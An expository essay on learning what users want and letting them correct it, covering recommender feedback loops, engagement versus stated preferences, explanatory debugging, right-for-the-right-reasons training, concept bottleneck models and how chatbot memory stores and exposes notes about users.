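Shneiderman and Maes (1997), in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, debated whether people should hand such choices to software. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, built software agents, by which she meant programs that learn a user's interests and act on them without waiting for instructions. Her agent Letizia extracted keywords from the web pages a user visited, then looked ahead through the links on the current page for others the user might like. Maes argued that people with too much to do have to delegate. Her reasons were that people were using computers for more and more tasks, that the web was too large and disorderly to display, and that the typical user had less training than in the past. She said she wouldn't fix her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

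Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, preferred direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects and immediately see the effect of each action. His FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity, and people narrowed the choice with sliders. He argued that users can take responsibility for the result if they can predict what the software will do. After one debate, he found that almost all the photographs a colleague had taken with his autofocus camera were unusable. The colleague hadn't known that the camera focused on a small area in the centre of the frame, and it had focused on a poster behind the speakers.

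By the end, Shneiderman and Maes were closer than the title suggests. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms "below the table" if the interface stayed predictable. Maes said she worked on tasks where mistakes, such as suggesting a dull web page, do little harm, and she insisted that users must understand an agent and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman approvingly quoted one of her design principles, to make the user model available to the user. Her argument is therefore a good one for letting a program choose, but not for hiding what the program has learned.

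### Whether behaviour shows what people want

The vector update treats a finished film as evidence that the viewer wanted it. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a "revealed preference", and one that the person reports a "stated preference". In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) doubt that revealed preferences show what people really want. They describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Refilling the bowl may make things worse, since the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

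Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only what the reflective self values. The user views items one at a time. Each is worth v on average, but viewing it costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item there is a probability q that she still gets something out of continuing. Once she has had enough, she leaves only if the impulsive self lets her, and after each item there is a probability p that she goes on to the next without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. The averages are

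items viewed = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

net benefit = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

In each formula the first term covers the part of the visit that she values and the second covers the part after she has had enough. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her real interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
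| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that records only the length of a visit can't distinguish the second row from the fourth. If the content in the fourth row were any more moreish, visiting would leave the user worse off than not visiting, so she would stay away and her viewing would fall from ten items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the level that maximises viewing always leaves the user with no net benefit. In their model, the platform's only aim is to make its users happy, so the mistake doesn't depend on advertising or greed.

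The model shows that this can happen but not how often it does. It also assumes that users know roughly what a visit is worth to them. Moreish content may also be better, in which case some moreishness is good for users.

Someone who trusts behavioural data could answer that a platform should measure whether people come back. Netflix does something like this, since *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* describes plays and thumbs as proxies for long-term retention. Return visits are better evidence than the length of one visit, because in the model people avoid a platform that leaves them worse off. But return visits are a coarse measure, since the users in all four rows of the table keep coming back, though one gets a benefit of 10 from each visit and another gets nothing.

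### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how far engagement and stated preferences diverge. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed each user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

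The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than the newest ones by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets normally vary) and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Overall, people liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better, by 0.06, but they liked its political tweets less than the newest ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Engagement was evidently a weak guide to what these users wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets.

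Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets using that person's answers. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, so a real platform might find more civil tweets from political opponents.

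There are good reasons not to rely on stated preferences alone. Milli and colleagues note that economists often give more weight to what people do, because statements may not predict behaviour and people may give the answers they think a researcher wants. Someone may say she wants less anger in her feed because that is the respectable answer. Survey answers are also much scarcer than clicks, which makes them harder to predict. Milli and colleagues propose giving stated preferences more weight while still using engagement data. At a workshop, experts from seven content platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay, so a platform may not have to choose between using stated preferences and keeping its users.

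#### Some actions are better evidence than others

Platforms can also choose which behaviour to learn from. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. Users tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their own values (average correlation 0.30). But among those accounts' posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched less well (-0.15), especially for Democrats (-0.23, compared with -0.04 for Republicans).

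The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlations were only 0.06 for Republicans and -0.07 for Democrats, presumably because people often reply to argue. Published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that ratio, a post with a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.10. A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of an angry reply scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29, so it ranks higher.

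Epstein and colleagues suspect that people reply to posts they object to and are then shown more of them. They haven't tested this causally, and they had value labels for only 961 engagement events from 149 people, with few replies among those events. If they are right, the main problem is that the system treats an argument as a stronger sign of interest than a like, rather than that it learns from behaviour.

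### Learning from choices the system shaped

Repeated exposure of this sort creates a feedback loop, in which a system learns from choices it helped to shape. Suppose a viewer likes thrillers and comedies equally and watches half of whatever she is offered. Her film service starts by slightly overestimating her interest in thrillers and shows her 18 thrillers and two comedies. She watches nine thrillers and one comedy. If the service counts only what she watched, it will estimate that she prefers thrillers by nine to one, and next time it may offer no comedies at all. Dividing by the number shown would give the right answer, 50% for each, but the figure for comedies would rest on only two films, and the service would have no evidence about kinds of film it never showed her.

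Researchers have mostly studied such loops in simulations, with mixed results. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that repeated cycles made users behave more alike, and that the users who became most alike tended to be the ones the recommendations served worst. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) found that feedback increased uniformity in some settings and reduced it in others. The results also depend on what researchers measure. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that a recommender can lead each person to explore more widely and still concentrate overall demand. This would happen, for example, if everyone tried the same new genre.

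Luo and colleagues studied a feedback loop on a Chinese video service. In spring 2022, the service had 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For one week, it raised the clips' ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. The effect is surprisingly large, since only 18% of the treated users saw a reminder (against 2% of the others) and nobody got more than one boosted showing.

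Their explanation is that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, and so had rarely tested it by showing them celebrity videos. The reminders supplied the missing evidence, and the recommender then offered more celebrity content. Luo and colleagues may be right that this corrected a mistaken estimate of what users wanted, but their evidence is that people watched more. The platform had started the campaign because it thought people were watching too much at night, and the extra viewing can't show whether users valued the new videos or just found them hard to resist.

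#### Whether recommenders change people

A loop can also change the person whose tastes the system is trying to learn. The evidence is mostly about political opinions, which are easier to survey than tastes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, people chose videos about gun control or the minimum wage from either a balanced set of suggestions or one in which three out of four shared the slant of the video they had just watched. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but had no detectable polarising effect on their opinions. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out slower effects.

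Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a longer test in the summer of 2023. They paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one made opinions on current issues somewhat more conservative. For instance, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Switching didn't detectably change party allegiance.

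Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, even though that comparison included about three times as many people. Gauthier and colleagues say this is partly because the algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed after it was switched off. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

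This also complicates the Twitter comparison. Milli and colleagues used the newest tweets from followed accounts as their baseline because people choose whom to follow, but acknowledge that the algorithm may have introduced people to some of those accounts.

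## Showing reasons and accepting corrections

Alice can understand the words that her email program relies on, unlike the numbers in a film viewer's vector. An inspectable system shows users what it has learned and what their feedback changed. If her program were inspectable, Alice could correct the reason for a choice as well as the result.

Kulesza and colleagues call this approach explanatory debugging. The program shows its reasons for each prediction, the user corrects any wrong reasons, and the program shows what changed as a result. They expected this to give users better mental models of how the system works, and so to help them correct it faster.

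### Seven principles and a prototype

Kulesza and colleagues' seven principles draw on earlier studies of how people use explanations. Three are about explaining and four about correcting. A prototype called EluciDebug puts them into practice. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders.

| Principle | What it requires | What EluciDebug does |
|---|---|---|
| Be sound | Don't describe the model as simpler than it is | Shows each word in a size that reflects how strongly it favoured a folder, then shows how the words and the folders' sizes combine into a prediction |
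| Be complete | Don't leave out anything the model uses | Charts every word the model can use, and gives its confidence in each prediction |
| Don't overwhelm | Keep the explanation short enough to follow | Starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | Let people correct the explanation itself | Lets users add or remove words, or drag a word's bar up or down |
| Be reversible | Let people take back a mistake | Has an undo button with no limit |
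| Honour feedback | Don't let a correction fade away | Rescales corrections as more labelled messages arrive |
| Show incremental changes | Make even small effects visible | Marks numbers that rose or fell with arrows, and shades messages whose predicted folder has just changed |

The principles sometimes conflict. A full account of a neural network, or of a model that uses 10,000 words, would overwhelm most people, but a simpler account can be unsound or incomplete. Describing the neural network as if it were a decision tree is unsound, because a different model made the prediction. Listing only the ten most important of the 10,000 words may be sound, but it is incomplete. EluciDebug avoids the problem by using a naive Bayes model with a short list of words, which is simple enough to show in full. In preliminary tests, increasing the list from 10 to 50 words did not make the model more accurate.

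### What happens when someone drags a bar

EluciDebug uses the same word formula as Alice's email sorter, with one difference. Ordinary naive Bayes adds 1 to every word's count so that a word new to a folder doesn't get a probability of zero. EluciDebug lets the user change this added number, called the smoothing term:

P(word | folder) = (the word's smoothing term + times the word occurs in the folder) / (sum of all smoothing terms + all words in the folder)

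Suppose the hockey folder contains 100 words in total, drawn from the model's ten distinct words, and "playoff" occurs three times. With every smoothing term at 1, the probability of "playoff" is (1 + 3)/(10 + 100) = 4/110, or 3.6%. If a user drags the bar for "playoff" upwards and raises its smoothing term to 5, the probability becomes (5 + 3)/(14 + 100) = 8/114, or 7.0%. If "playoff" has a probability of 3.6% in the baseball folder and all else is equal, a message that contains it once goes from a 50% chance of being about hockey to 66%. The other nine words each become slightly less probable in the hockey folder because the denominator has grown.

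Without further adjustment, this correction would fade as the folder filled up. With ten times as much mail, the folder would contain 1,000 words and "playoff" would occur 30 times. A smoothing term of 5 would then give 35/1,014, or 3.5%, hardly more than the 3.1% without a correction. EluciDebug therefore increases the smoothing terms in proportion to the counts, to 50 for "playoff" and 140 in total, which gives 80/1,140, again 7.0%. Kulesza and colleagues say this matters because people are less willing to keep giving feedback when a system doesn't seem to use it, and they cite a study of learning thermostats as evidence.

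### Better during the session, worse with every word

Kulesza and colleagues tested the prototype on 77 people with no more than introductory programming experience. Forty used the full EluciDebug, and 37 used a black-box version that gave no reasons and accepted only labels. Everyone started with ten labelled messages, five about hockey and five about baseball, and 1,185 unlabelled ones. They had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The researchers measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and rarely includes others.

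| Average result | With explanations | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 during the session, with a limited list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 recomputed afterwards, with all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Mental-model score (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

During the session, the group with explanations did better. On average they added 35 words, removed eight and adjusted others 18 times, and each piece of their feedback raised F1 about twice as much as one from the black-box group. Their mental-model scores were 52% higher, mostly because they recognised words that affected predictions but had no obvious link to either sport. Few people in either group understood that a folder's size also affects predictions, although EluciDebug showed this in a bar graph.

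The result reversed when Kulesza and colleagues retrained each person's classifier on all the words in the messages that person had labelled. This analysis compared 182 labels with 47 and left out the corrections to individual words. The explanation group's classifiers scored slightly higher (0.87) than they had with both labels and word corrections on the limited list (0.85). The black-box group's program had used only ten words at a time, and removing that limit raised the group's score from 0.77 to 0.94. The early advantage of explanations therefore owed a good deal to the ten-word limit, which EluciDebug needed to keep its explanations short.

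Which result matters more depends on how many examples there are and how long they take to label. The black-box users labelled about six messages a minute, since most people can tell hockey from baseball at a glance. Alice couldn't do the same because she had only a few messages from Bob. The black-box group never did better than the explanation group for the same number of feedback actions, even with all words included. But the word tools seem to have drawn people away from labelling. Three people with EluciDebug labelled nothing, while everyone in the black-box group labelled at least 56 messages. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of feedback may be best where labelling is quick.

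### Corrections for neural networks

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning, which adds reasons to active learning. It works with any classifier, including neural networks, which have no list of word probabilities for a user to edit. In each round, the learner selects an example and shows the user its prediction and the parts of the input that contributed most to it. The user can then correct either the prediction or the reasons.

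Letting people correct a model's reasons matters most when the model is right for the wrong reasons, because a correct label would only confirm its prediction. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) mentions a model meant to help hospitals prioritise pneumonia patients. It had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to be readmitted, which was true in its training data only because those patients had received better care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed that care could have put patients with asthma in danger.

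Teso and Kersting's program, CAIPI, finds the reasons for a prediction with a technique called LIME. To explain why a message went into the sports folder, LIME makes many copies of it with random words missing, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. If Alice marks "Bob" as irrelevant, CAIPI makes new copies of the message in which his name is missing or different, labels them all "sports", and adds them to the training data.

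A small invented model shows why this works. It adds a weight for "hockey" to a weight for "Bob", and the total must be 1 for a sports message. If the only example contains both words, weights of 0 and 1 fit just as well as weights of 1 and 0. Adding a copy of the example without "Bob", which must also total 1, forces the weight for "hockey" to be 1 and the weight for "Bob" to be 0. *LIMEADE* (2020) uses generated examples in a similar way, to let users correct an opaque model in the same terms as its explanations.

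Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, tested the idea on pictures of clothing. Each picture had a small patch in one corner whose shade revealed the correct answer in the training data but was random in the test data. A network without corrections got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. A simulated user that never made mistakes supplied the corrections, so these results are for perfect feedback.

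#### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross and colleagues change what training tries to minimise, instead of adding examples. Their method, also called "right for the right reasons", uses the formula

total loss = label error + λ1 × Σ(A × G)² + λ2 × Σθ²

The first sum covers every input of every training example, such as each word of each message. A is 1 if a person has marked that input as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. G is the input gradient, which measures how sensitive the model is to a small change in the input. To compute it, the program adds the logarithms of the probabilities of all possible answers and takes the derivative with respect to that input. The last term keeps the parameters, θ, from growing too large, and the constants λ1 and λ2 set the weight of each penalty.

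Suppose a sorter has two folders. Each word in a message adds its weight to a score, and a standard curve turns the score into a probability p that the message belongs in the sports folder. The gradient for "Bob" is then the word's weight × (1 - 2p). If the weight is 2 and p is 90%, the gradient is -1.6, and its square is 2.56. With λ1 at 0.04, the penalty is 0.10, about the same as the label error of 0.11 when sports is the correct folder. If training moves one unit of weight from "Bob" to "hockey", a message that contains each word once still gets 90%, so the label error doesn't change. But the penalty falls to about 0.03, which pushes training toward "hockey".

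Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ1 so that the label error and the penalty are about equal. If the penalty is far too large, the model does no better than guessing. They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner whose shade revealed the digit. Without the penalty, a network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of test images in which the shade was random. Penalising the network for relying on the squares restored its accuracy to about the 96% it reached on ordinary digits.

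#### The sugar-beet leaves

Schramowski and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on a real scientific problem. They trained a network to distinguish healthy sugar-beet leaves from fungus-infected ones, using images with many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera records. Its 99% accuracy seemed suspiciously high. Heat maps showed that it identified infected samples by the agar, the nutrient gel under the pieces of leaf, which reflected light differently beneath infected leaves. A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a classification, and this one judgment supplied a correction for every image.

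After the correction, accuracy fell to 95%. To test each network without the clue, the researchers replaced the background in the test images with an average colour, calculated in two ways. The original network got 81% right with one replacement and 50%, no better than chance, with the other. The corrected network got 87% and 82%. In a separate test on photographs, a network had learned to recognise horses by a text tag in the corner, and correcting this lowered its accuracy from 78% to 73%. A developer who looked only at ordinary test accuracy would have rejected both corrections.

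Corrections don't always work completely. With ordinary colour images of the leaves, the network still relied partly on the background whatever settings the researchers tried, probably because three colour channels gave it too little information about the disease.

### Correcting a concept instead of a pixel

Radiologists think in terms such as "bone spur", so marking pixels is an awkward way for them to express what they know. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that uses the same terms. The model first estimates a set of concepts from the image, then computes its answer from those estimates alone. If it wrongly detects a bone spur because of a flaw in the x-ray, the radiologist can correct that value and the model recomputes how severe the arthritis is.

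They trained such models on about 36,000 knee x-rays, with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. The typical error (root mean square error) was between 0.42 and 0.44, about the same as for an ordinary network. Replacing two of the estimated concepts with their true values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In a second task, identifying 200 species of bird, the models were less accurate than an ordinary network, with error rates of 20% to 24% compared with 17.5%. But when the researchers changed the backgrounds that had gone with each species in training, the models were more accurate than the ordinary network, with error rates of about 48% to 50% compared with 63%.

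The researchers simulated these corrections using the true values from the datasets, and for the birds they assumed that a person never misjudges a feature such as wing colour. The x-ray values came mostly from a single radiologist, which makes that test more realistic. Koh and colleagues think a radiologist and a model together might outperform either alone, but say this needs careful studies with people.

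Unlike correcting a word in EluciDebug, correcting a concept changes only the current case and does not train the model, so it belongs to the decision loop. The correction can't harm the next patient's result, but the radiologist may have to correct the same mistake again in a later case.

#### Concepts in newer models

Koh and colleagues' method requires someone to label the concepts in the training data. According to *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (2026), later methods reduce this work by adding concepts to existing models or by having a language model propose them. But *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the field still lacks a principled way to correct concepts while a model is in use.

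*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that turns an image into a written caption, then classifies the image from that caption. The researchers took test images from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong and added one correct concept to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points across the datasets, including a rise from 60.6% to 72.8% on pictures of flowers. However, they chose each concept from the top of the list for the true class, which nearly gave the model the answer. A real user might know that the answer is wrong without knowing which detail would fix it.

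*TRACE* (2026) describes a way to edit a language model's internal numbers while the model is writing. A program matches the numbers for the latest token to one of a set of learned concepts. If that concept is harmful, the program shifts the numbers towards a harmless concept before the model produces the next token. Because these edits are automatic, the method makes the model's concepts adjustable but doesn't let users inspect the model.

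### Whether the reasons shown are the real ones

A correction can fix a model's reasoning only if the explanation is faithful, meaning it shows the reasons the model actually uses. EluciDebug's explanations are faithful almost by definition, because the word probabilities it displays are the model's own parameters. LIME's explanations are approximations based on randomly altered copies of the input, so the reasons for the same prediction can differ between runs. Schramowski and colleagues ran LIME ten times and kept the parts it identified most often.

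One way to check an explanation is to remove a supposed reason and see whether the predictions change. Ross and colleagues combined flower and tumour measurements so that a network could use either set to predict the label. When they removed the flower measurements from the test data, accuracy fell from 92% to 81%, so the network must have been relying on them. Input gradients revealed this, but LIME identified only one important measurement, which came from the tumour data. Someone who corrected LIME's explanation would not have addressed the network's reliance on the flower measurements. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this may be an unusually hard case for LIME, which works best when it can hide a few meaningful parts of an input.

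Gradients can also be misleading, because when a model is very confident, a small change to an input hardly affects the predicted probability, even if that input was decisive. In the two-folder sorter, the effect of "Bob" on the probability is his weight × p(1 - p). This is a quarter of his weight at 50% confidence, but only a hundredth at 99%. An explanation based on this number could therefore show almost no effect when the model relies most heavily on his name. The penalty uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which worked better in practice.

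Concept models can be unfaithful in a less obvious way. When Koh and colleagues trained a model with very little emphasis on getting the concepts right, replacing its concept estimates with the true values slightly increased its error. The number labelled "bone spur" had presumably come to carry other useful information, which the correction erased. Similarly, a chatbot's account of its own reasons is just more generated text, so correcting it may not change whatever produced the answer.

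### Whether people can tell a good reason from a bad one

Good advice about which inputs matter can greatly reduce the number of training examples a model needs. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, on small coloured images, a network without such advice needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy. When they penalised the network for relying on any pixels irrelevant to one valid rule, it needed fewer than 100. But when they penalised it for relying on the pixels that rule depended on, it did worse than with no advice until it had enough examples to learn a different rule.

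*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) describes a similar advantage in theory. Learning can be significantly easier if a teacher labels two examples and also names a feature that distinguishes them. The original 2018 result required the teacher's feedback to always follow the rules, but the newer algorithms are designed to tolerate exceptions.

Ordinary users will make exceptions, partly because some valid reasons look wrong. Qu, Arguello and Wang point out that in product reviews the word "problems" predicts a positive opinion, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had none. A user who saw "problems" listed as positive evidence might well delete it. A doctor who saw asthma listed as a sign of low risk would also object, but would be right. The explanation alone doesn't show which objection is correct, because that depends on how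 the data came about.

Schramowski and colleagues note that even experts don't always know the right reasons, and a leaf in the early stages of disease can look healthy to a biologist. The biologist's correction was fairly safe because it only ruled out the background, so the network could still learn which parts of the leaf were useful. When experts can't name a good reason in advance, Ross and colleagues suggest training several models in turn and penalising each one for using the same reasons as the earlier ones. An expert can then compare the models and choose the most sensible one.

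The timing of explanations also affects the quality of the advice. Teso and Kersting warn that a model's first explanations can be arbitrarily bad and may draw a person's attention to irrelevant details. They suggest hiding explanations for the first few rounds, although early mistakes are also a chance to collect informative corrections.

### Whether a local fix causes trouble elsewhere

A sensible correction can go wrong. Alice sees that the program put Bob's hockey message in the "Bob" folder because of his name, so she tells it to ignore the word "Bob". This moves the hockey message to the right folder, but his name was also the main evidence for putting his other mail in the "Bob" folder, where she wants it. Lowering the importance of "Bob" relative to "hockey" would have been better than removing his name altogether. Many features similarly matter only in certain contexts, so Ross and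 colleagues mark irrelevant inputs separately for each example.

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, measured the effect of such choices. They gave 25 people with machine-learning experience a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive. The classifier started with about 6,460 words and phrases, and each person decided whether to keep or remove 56 of the most informative ones. For each one, the screen showed examples of its use and how accurate the model would be with and without it, based on 100 reviews. The researchers tested the final model on a separate set of 2,500 reviews that nobody saw during the task.

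On the 100 reviews, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807. On the unseen reviews, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People thought they were improving the model, but on average their changes made no difference on new reviews or made it slightly worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the changes fit the quirks of those 100 reviews.

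That may not be the whole explanation, because the participants paid little attention to the score, rating its importance at only 2 out of 5. Of the 28 words they removed on average, 14 matched the score's suggestions, and about 13 would have matched by chance. They relied much more on how positive or negative a word sounded, as did 100 crowdworkers in a companion experiment. The score may also have been a poor guide, since removing a single word changed it by between 0.04 and 0.05 on average, which seems far too much for one word in 6,460.

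To test whether the result generalised, Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations with film reviews, tweets and emails, using several learning algorithms and ways of choosing words. Overall, the word choices had no reliable effect. They helped slightly with 500 labelled texts and hurt slightly with 5,000. This fits the EluciDebug result, in which advice about words helped most when labels were scarce.

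The study doesn't show that explanatory debugging fails, because participants saw how a word affected the score but not how the model used it, and they could only keep or remove the word. Wu and colleagues accept that fuller explanations might lead to better choices. They also list EluciDebug among the systems that don't set aside messages for checking a user's changes, so its users could overfit without warning. EluciDebug shades messages whose predicted folder has changed, but users can't tell from the shading whether the new folder is right.

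One suggestion is to treat corrections as uncertain evidence instead of commands. This protects the model from mistaken corrections, but it conflicts with the principle of always honouring feedback, and people may give up on a program that seems to override their corrections. The penalty for wrong reasons is a compromise, because it discourages the model from using a feature without forbidding it. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, found tension among the principles and no general method that satisfies all of them.

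A system can also show people the wider effects of a change before they commit to it. *Orbit* (2024), a framework for designing systems that rank items by several goals at once, shows results for individual examples alongside results for the whole dataset, so that users don't generalise from a single case. In an email program, a preview could show Alice that ignoring Bob's name would fix one message about hockey but leave the "Bob" folder almost empty.

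## Seeing and editing what a system has learned about you

When Alice's email program explains a prediction, the explanation covers only one message, not what the program has learned about her over months of use. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued for scrutable user models, which let people examine and correct what a system has learned about them.

*Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (Kay, 2001) gives the example of Jane, who reads a personalised electronic newspaper. If it offers her a story about a Flipper film, she should be able to see which inferred interest led to the choice and the evidence for that interest. The evidence might be her high ratings for several films about animals, or orders passed on by an online shop. Kay's group stored each piece of evidence with its source, so that the interface could show what the system had concluded and why.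 Kay's main reason for showing this was to give users control. Once people know that a page has adapted to them, they naturally wonder what someone else would see and whether they are missing something.

*How to give the user a sense of control* describes an early attempt, a teaching system called Tutor3 that let students change their own user models. In a qualitative evaluation, participants could generally understand how the material had adapted to them and how to control it, but the evaluation also revealed serious challenges.

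Four tests help to judge how close a system comes to Kay's ideal. The record should be complete, covering everything the system uses to adapt to the person. She should be able to understand it and to edit it, and her edits should change what the system does afterwards. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. A film viewer's vector might be a complete record, but she couldn't understand it. If the service gave her a readable page of interests that its recommender ignored, she could edit the page without changing her suggestions.

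### How chatbot memory works

A chatbot's memory of a user usually consists of written notes, and saving one doesn't change the model's parameters. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a quick dinner and mentions that she is vegetarian. The model can call a tool that stores a sentence such as "User is vegetarian". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined logs in which this tool is named "bio". When she asks for a week of meals a month later, the software adds the stored sentence to the model's prompt alongside her request.

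The extraction step has changed since ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024. At launch, the model wrote notes only during a chat, and mostly after a strong cue such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that the company began rolling out in June 2026, in which a background process combines many past chats into one body of memory and revises old entries. For example, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a note that she went. OpenAI says it made the change because saved notes go stale, and gives the example of a user who is back home but still gets suggestions for takeaway food in Singapore.

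Anthropic's Claude stores its notes as a set of short topics and updates them during the chat. On paid plans, Claude can also find the same information by searching a user's earlier conversations when the user asks about them.

Because the notes are in ordinary language, they do much better on the second test than a film viewer's vector does. But a readable summary can still leave out important details. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion Deltarune started on OpenAI's user forum, one user imagined detailed notes on medication, timelines and safety being reduced to a line about insomnia and sleep medication. That line would be true, and the person it describes might well approve it, but it would be a poor basis for advice.

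### What ends up in the notes

Dash and colleagues studied what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, who donated their ChatGPT histories. The users obtained these histories under European data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. ChatGPT had stored memories about 65 of the users, 2,050 in total, or about 32 each.

Only 84 of the memories (4%) followed a user's request to save one, so the system created the other 96% without being asked. The count identified requests by trigger words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so it would have missed requests phrased differently. Only a large number of missed requests would change the overall result.

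A larger study, Zaman and Hoque's *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), reached nearly the same figure after analysing the histories of 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched for trigger phrases in several languages and allowed for misspellings, but still found no explicit request for more than 95% of memory entries. They see a stark disconnect between this and OpenAI's description of memory as something users control. Dash and colleagues are less critical, and I think they are more accurate on this narrow point, because OpenAI's policy did allow ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked.

 

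The stored material was often personal. Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify each memory. It marked 52% as containing psychological information, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals as well as notes such as one that someone has "a fear of failure" about career decisions. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT was not supposed to store sensitive details such as health information unless the user asked, yet 35% of participants had health information in their memories. These percentages are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels for personal data matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

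Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the notes were directly grounded in what the user had said, which leaves about five of the average person's 32 notes with weaker support. Zaman and Hoque report that the memory system tended to turn passing mentions of symptoms into lasting diagnoses, so someone who asks about a bad week of sleep could be recorded as having insomnia. Both datasets come from the older system of individual notes, and Zaman and Hoque's collection ended in February 2026, four months before OpenAI's new system arrived.

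### What users can see, change and delete

The three best-known chatbots now each have a page where users can read and correct what the system has stored. Google added its version, called Memory summary, to Gemini in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a page that sorts details into categories such as work, relationships and interests, and includes a history of changes. Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge also got it to work on a free account elsewhere.

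The remaining details are in the companies' help pages and privacy notices: OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A summary, with sources under some answers | A summary in categories | A list of short topics |
| What else can shape answers | Details and sources that the summary omits | Past chats and connected apps | Past chats, if search is on |
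| How to make a correction | Type it, or highlight the text | Edit the text, or type an instruction | Edit or delete a topic, or ask in a chat |
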